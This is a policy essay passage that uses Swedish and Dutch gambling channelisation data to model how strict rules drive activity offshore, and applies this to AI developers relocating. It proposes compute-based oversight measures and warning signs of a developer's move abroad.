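Sweden's rate was well below 50 percent before the country opened its market to licensed competition in 2019. The regulator has since estimated it at 86 percent for 2023, 85 percent for 2024 and 84 percent for 2025. According to Blask, a company that sells gambling data, the latest figure is the average of 89 percent from a survey and 78 percent from web traffic. Sweden's target is 90 percent.

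For the survey, the polling company Verian questioned 6,744 adults in early 2026, of whom 4,175 had gambled in the past year. It asked how much they had staked the last time they gambled and whether the site had a Swedish licence. If someone said they had used an unlicensed site but named a licensed one, the regulator corrected the answer. It also dropped the largest 1 percent of stakes in each part of the market, to stop a mistyped zero from distorting the result. Dropping outliers is sensible, but some of those stakes may have been real, and very heavy gamblers are the people a regulator most needs to count. The survey also didn't measure how often people gamble, because it asked only about the last occasion.

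Spelinspektionen compares web visits from Sweden to licensed sites with visits to unlicensed ones, of which it had found 2,186 by April 2026. It buys the visit numbers from companies whose models it can't fully inspect, and these numbers generally leave out apps. Apps bring licensed companies 38 percent of their revenue, but unlicensed companies hardly use them, so this method understates the licensed share.

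The regulator also leaves out one class of unlicensed sites, which pushes the rate up. It excludes them because they often also offer things like bartering and news, but they received 35 percent of all visits to unlicensed sites in 2025 (SBC News, 2026). Including them would lower the traffic result from 78 to about 70 percent.

The overall rate also hides a big difference between products. Licensed companies have 95 percent of sports betting but only 68 percent of online casino play, measured by web traffic. The survey puts those shares at 89 and 81 percent. Most of the unlicensed sites on the regulator's list offer casino games, and only six offer betting alone. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by publishing one figure that combined customer-service chatbots with models that can help someone write a computer virus.

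Companies in the industry use similar methods and get lower rates. ATG, a large Swedish betting company, estimated a rate between 72 and 84 percent for the last quarter of 2025, compared with between 69 and 82 percent a year earlier, according to Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden*. BOS has also criticised the regulator's estimates, and SoloAzar's *Gambling Authority’s Latest Report Highlights Ongoing Channelization Issues in Sweden* (2025) reports its point that the 2024 figure no longer used data from H2 Gambling Capital. Spelinspektionen replies that the industry makes different assumptions, which greatly affect the results. Publishing a range, as ATG does, seems more honest, given that the regulator's own two methods produce results 11 percentage points apart.

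### Whether taxes and limits drive gamblers away

Licensed companies argue that strict rules and high taxes send their customers to illegal competitors. This is plausible, since a company that pays more tax may offer worse odds or smaller bonuses, and a customer who reaches a deposit limit has to stop or go elsewhere. SBC News' *BOS study signals clear channelisation liabilities of Swedish Gambling* (2025) reports that BOS compared Sweden with Denmark and blamed restrictive rules for Sweden's lower channelisation rate in online casinos. But Denmark's overall lead is only about six points, which is less than the difference between the results of Sweden's two methods.

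Other Nordic countries don't fit the argument neatly either. BOS gives 91.5 percent for Norway and 48 percent for Finland, and both countries have relied on state monopolies, which are about as restrictive as a legal market can be. If those figures are even roughly comparable, strictness can't be the main reason they differ.

The Netherlands offers a more direct test because it tightened its rules sharply. In October 2024 it introduced a monthly limit on net deposits of €700, or €300 for players under 24. A company can raise the limit only if the customer shows they can afford it. The tax on gambling revenue then rose from 30.5 to 34.2 percent in January 2025 and to 37.8 percent a year later.

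The limits seem to have protected people who stayed with licensed sites. Their average monthly loss fell from €160 in the first half of 2024 to €124 in the second half of 2025. A Dutch government letter published by Officiële bekendmakingen describes the benefit as lasting. But because each limit applies to one account, some players legally got round it by using several. In 2025 the number of accounts in use each month rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million, while the number of players did not rise.

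It is harder to tell how many people left. A successful limit can reduce the licensed share of money, which critics point to, even if nobody leaves. Suppose licensed sites take €100 million and illegal ones €80 million, so the licensed share is 56 percent. If a limit cuts licensed customers' losses by €30 million, to €70 million, and illegal sites earn the same as before, the share drops to 47 percent even though nobody has moved.

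The regulator's newest figures show that the licensed share rose after the limits, from 54 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. Licensed revenue was lower in 2025, so for the share to rise that much, illegal revenue must have shrunk by more than 18 percent. That would be the opposite of what the industry predicted. But six months earlier, the regulator's corrected search data had shown illegal revenue growing steadily. The estimates are too unstable for either side to prove its case from them.

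The evidence on taxes is a little clearer. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), a joint study with the finance ministry, found that online revenue fell sharply after the limits began and then stayed fairly stable through the first tax rise. In the first half of 2026, when the tax was at its highest, licensed online revenue grew by about 11 percent, although the football World Cup probably helped.

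The tax still raised only about €2 million extra in 2025, far less than the €108 million the government had hoped for. The joint study's model suggests that the higher rate alone brought in €83 million, but that the market shrank, partly because of the limits, and this cancelled out most of the gain. The study concludes that nobody can separate the tax's effect on channelisation from that of the other changes, because all the changes came so close together.

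Michel Groothuizen, who chairs the Dutch regulator, has conceded part of the industry's argument. He said that illegal gambling is growing worldwide, helped by AI and cryptocurrency, but that Dutch protection measures may also have contributed (SBC News, 2026). In September 2026 he called it "naïve" to think that one national regulator could defeat a black market that crosses borders (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Chairman*). His partial concession is more believable than either the industry's position or a flat denial, since the regulator would have found it easier to defend its own rules.

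Strict limits seem very likely to drive some gamblers to unlicensed sites. Of the 53 people in the Swedish survey who explained why they had used an unlicensed site, about four (8 percent) had reached a gambling limit and about seven (13 percent) had barred themselves from licensed sites. These numbers are enough to show that this happens, but too small to show how often.

### A simple model of strictness and leakage

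A regulator that can't measure leakage precisely can still work out how much it could tolerate. Let *L* be the share of the activity that leaves, *r* the harm that remains under the rule, and *m* the harm the same activity does offshore. Both *r* and *m* are relative to the harm without any rule, which counts as 1:

relative harm = (1 − *L*) × *r* + *L* × *m*

Suppose a rule halves the harm among those who stay (*r* = 0.5), and those who leave do twice as much harm as before (*m* = 2). If nobody leaves, the relative harm is 0.5. If everyone leaves, it is 2. The rule does more harm than good once *L* is above this level:

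(1 − *r*) ÷ (*m* − *r*) = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = one third

A rule that passes this test may still be too strict. The table compares a mild rule with a strict one, using invented numbers.

| Rule | *r* | *L* | *m* | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | 5% | 2 | 0.77 |
| Strict | 0.4 | 25% | 2 | 0.80 |
| Strict, and harder to leave | 0.4 | 10% | 2 | 0.56 |
| Strict, with some supervision in the base country | 0.4 | 25% | 1.2 | 0.60 |

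The strict rule is better than no rule but slightly worse than the mild one, because the harm from the extra departures outweighs the extra protection. It becomes clearly better than the mild one if the government can keep more companies from leaving or get host countries to supervise those that do. How strict a government can usefully be depends on its power over payments, chips and foreign companies. If supervision abroad is good enough to bring *m* below 1, leakage can't make the rule worse than no rule, however many companies leave.

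Even in gambling, nobody has a reliable value for *m*. The Dutch figures imply that people on illegal sites lose about nine times as much as people on licensed ones, but this doesn't show that *m* is 9. Heavy gamblers are more likely to choose illegal sites, and many of them would lose a lot anywhere. Estimating *m* would require comparing what the same people lose on each kind of site.

### Applying the model to AI developers

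For AI, *L* should be the share of risk that leaves rather than the share of developers, because some developers' models are far more dangerous than others'. In another invented example, one of ten developers leaves, and *r* and *m* are still 0.5 and 2.

If the developer that leaves carries 60 percent of the risk, relative harm rises to 1.4, and the country would have been better off without the rule. If it carries 5 percent, relative harm is 0.575, and the rule has worked almost as well as if everyone had stayed. A regulator that counted companies would record a loss of 10 percent in both cases and calculate 0.65, making the same mistake as someone who judges the Dutch market by the number of players.

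A regulator would have to estimate each developer's share of the risk from evidence such as the size of its largest training runs, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, its security and its past incidents. These estimates would be rough. If the departing developer's share could be anywhere from 20 to 45 percent, relative harm could be anywhere from 0.8 to about 1.18, so the regulator would not know whether its rule had helped.

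The regulator would probably do better to concentrate on keeping the one or two developers whose departure could reverse the result. It could look for the demands that reduce risk most relative to how much they encourage developers to leave. For instance, letting inspectors see internal tests may take little of a developer's time, while a six-month wait before every release could make it lose its position at the frontier. If both reduced risk by the same amount, the regulator should start with the inspections.

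### What the model leaves out

In the model, *m* is fixed, but a developer may become less dangerous after it leaves. Redwood expects a developer that fled the United States to lose most of its chips and staff, which might cause it to fall behind the frontier. If this brought *m* down to 0.8, relative harm would be 0.68 even if the developer with 60 percent of the risk left. The improvement would be smaller if a competitor hired the staff, bought the chips and carried on with the same work.

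Irreversible harm is a more serious omission. If a government finds that a rule has driven gamblers to illegal sites, it can relax the rule, and many gamblers may come back. It can't recall a model whose weights a developer has published abroad, or undo an attack that killed thousands of people. An average can't represent this properly, so a regulator should consider the worst plausible leakage as well as the most likely amount. But the risk of irreversible harm abroad is not always a reason to be lenient, because a weak rule could allow the same harm at home.

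The model also combines harm to users with harm to everyone else, and the two can move in opposite directions. If a developer leaves and stops serving the country, *m* for its former users there may drop to almost zero, unless they switch to something worse. For people threatened by an attack or by stolen weights, *m* could still be 2 or more. A government should calculate the result for each group separately and then decide how much each should count.

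If a regulator softens its rules whenever *L* looks high, every developer has a reason to exaggerate how likely it is to leave. The regulator should check such threats itself before it proposes the rule, because a developer that has already left is unlikely to help estimate the damage.

### A channelisation rate for AI

An AI regulator could publish the share of large-scale computing power that belongs to developers under effective oversight, as a rough equivalent of the channelisation rate. Suppose chipmakers' records show sales of a million advanced chips to a group of countries, and inspected data centres account for 800,000. That leaves 200,000 unaccounted for, though some may be broken, in storage or spread among small businesses.

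Computing power is a better measure than the number of companies, but it doesn't track risk exactly. A developer with better methods could train a dangerous model on fewer chips, and someone who steals a model needs very few. The regulator could report the figure alongside others, such as how many of the most capable models it has tested before release.

The betting record suggests ways to avoid some measurement errors. Comparing two independent measures, such as chip sales and electricity use, would show the regulator how uncertain its estimate is, as Sweden's survey and traffic data do. The regulator should expect companies to manipulate any public data it relies on, as the Dutch regulator suspects three gambling sites of doing. It should also take its first measurement before a rule takes effect, and leave time between major changes where it safely can. The Netherlands introduced deposit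 limits and a tax rise within three months of each other, so it can no longer separate their effects.

### Warning signs that oversight is slipping

A yearly figure would come too late to stop a developer that was already moving, so a regulator also needs signs it can check every month. Each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A developer orders most of its new compute abroad | Cheaper power or faster permits | Agree on inspections with the host country before the data centre opens, and make them a condition of any export licence |
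| Senior research or security staff move to a foreign office | Visas, family or ordinary expansion | Ask which projects are moving, and require the officer responsible for safety to keep full access to them |
| The developer withholds new models from the country | A dispute over some other law | Ask whether it uses or sells the models elsewhere, and keep its reporting duties in force |
| Letters go unanswered, or the developer refers the regulator to another branch | Confusion inside a large company | Set a short deadline, then ask a court for daily fines or a suspension, and alert other regulators |
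| The developer reports less compute than its chip purchases suggest | Idle or resold chips | Inspect the data centres and check the power bills |

Orders for compute probably give the earliest warning of a move abroad, because a large data centre takes a long time to build and the developer has to arrange its power supply first. The host country is also easiest to bargain with at that stage, before it depends on the jobs and the developer depends on the site. Staff moves are harder to interpret, because five people who run the largest training project matter much more than fifty engineers opening a sales office.

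Regulators can easily misread why a company withholds a release. Apple kept Siri AI off European phones because of a competition law, and a regulator that took this as a protest against the AI Act might have loosened the wrong rule. A developer that stops releasing its best models anywhere but keeps buying chips is more worrying, because it may be using those models internally.

A regulator needs to act fastest when a developer ignores its letters, because waiting shows other developers that they can ignore it too. Britain's financial regulator wrote to HTX repeatedly for two years before suing. An AI regulator could avoid this delay by publishing its enforcement steps in advance, with a date for each. A missed deadline would then automatically trigger the next step, and officials wouldn't have to decide each time whether to confront a powerful company.

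If several signs appear together, the regulator should act while the developer's staff, chips and customers are still within reach. It could offer to drop a demand that does little for safety in return for a binding agreement on inspections that would still apply after a move. The developer has more reason to sign before it has paid to relocate.
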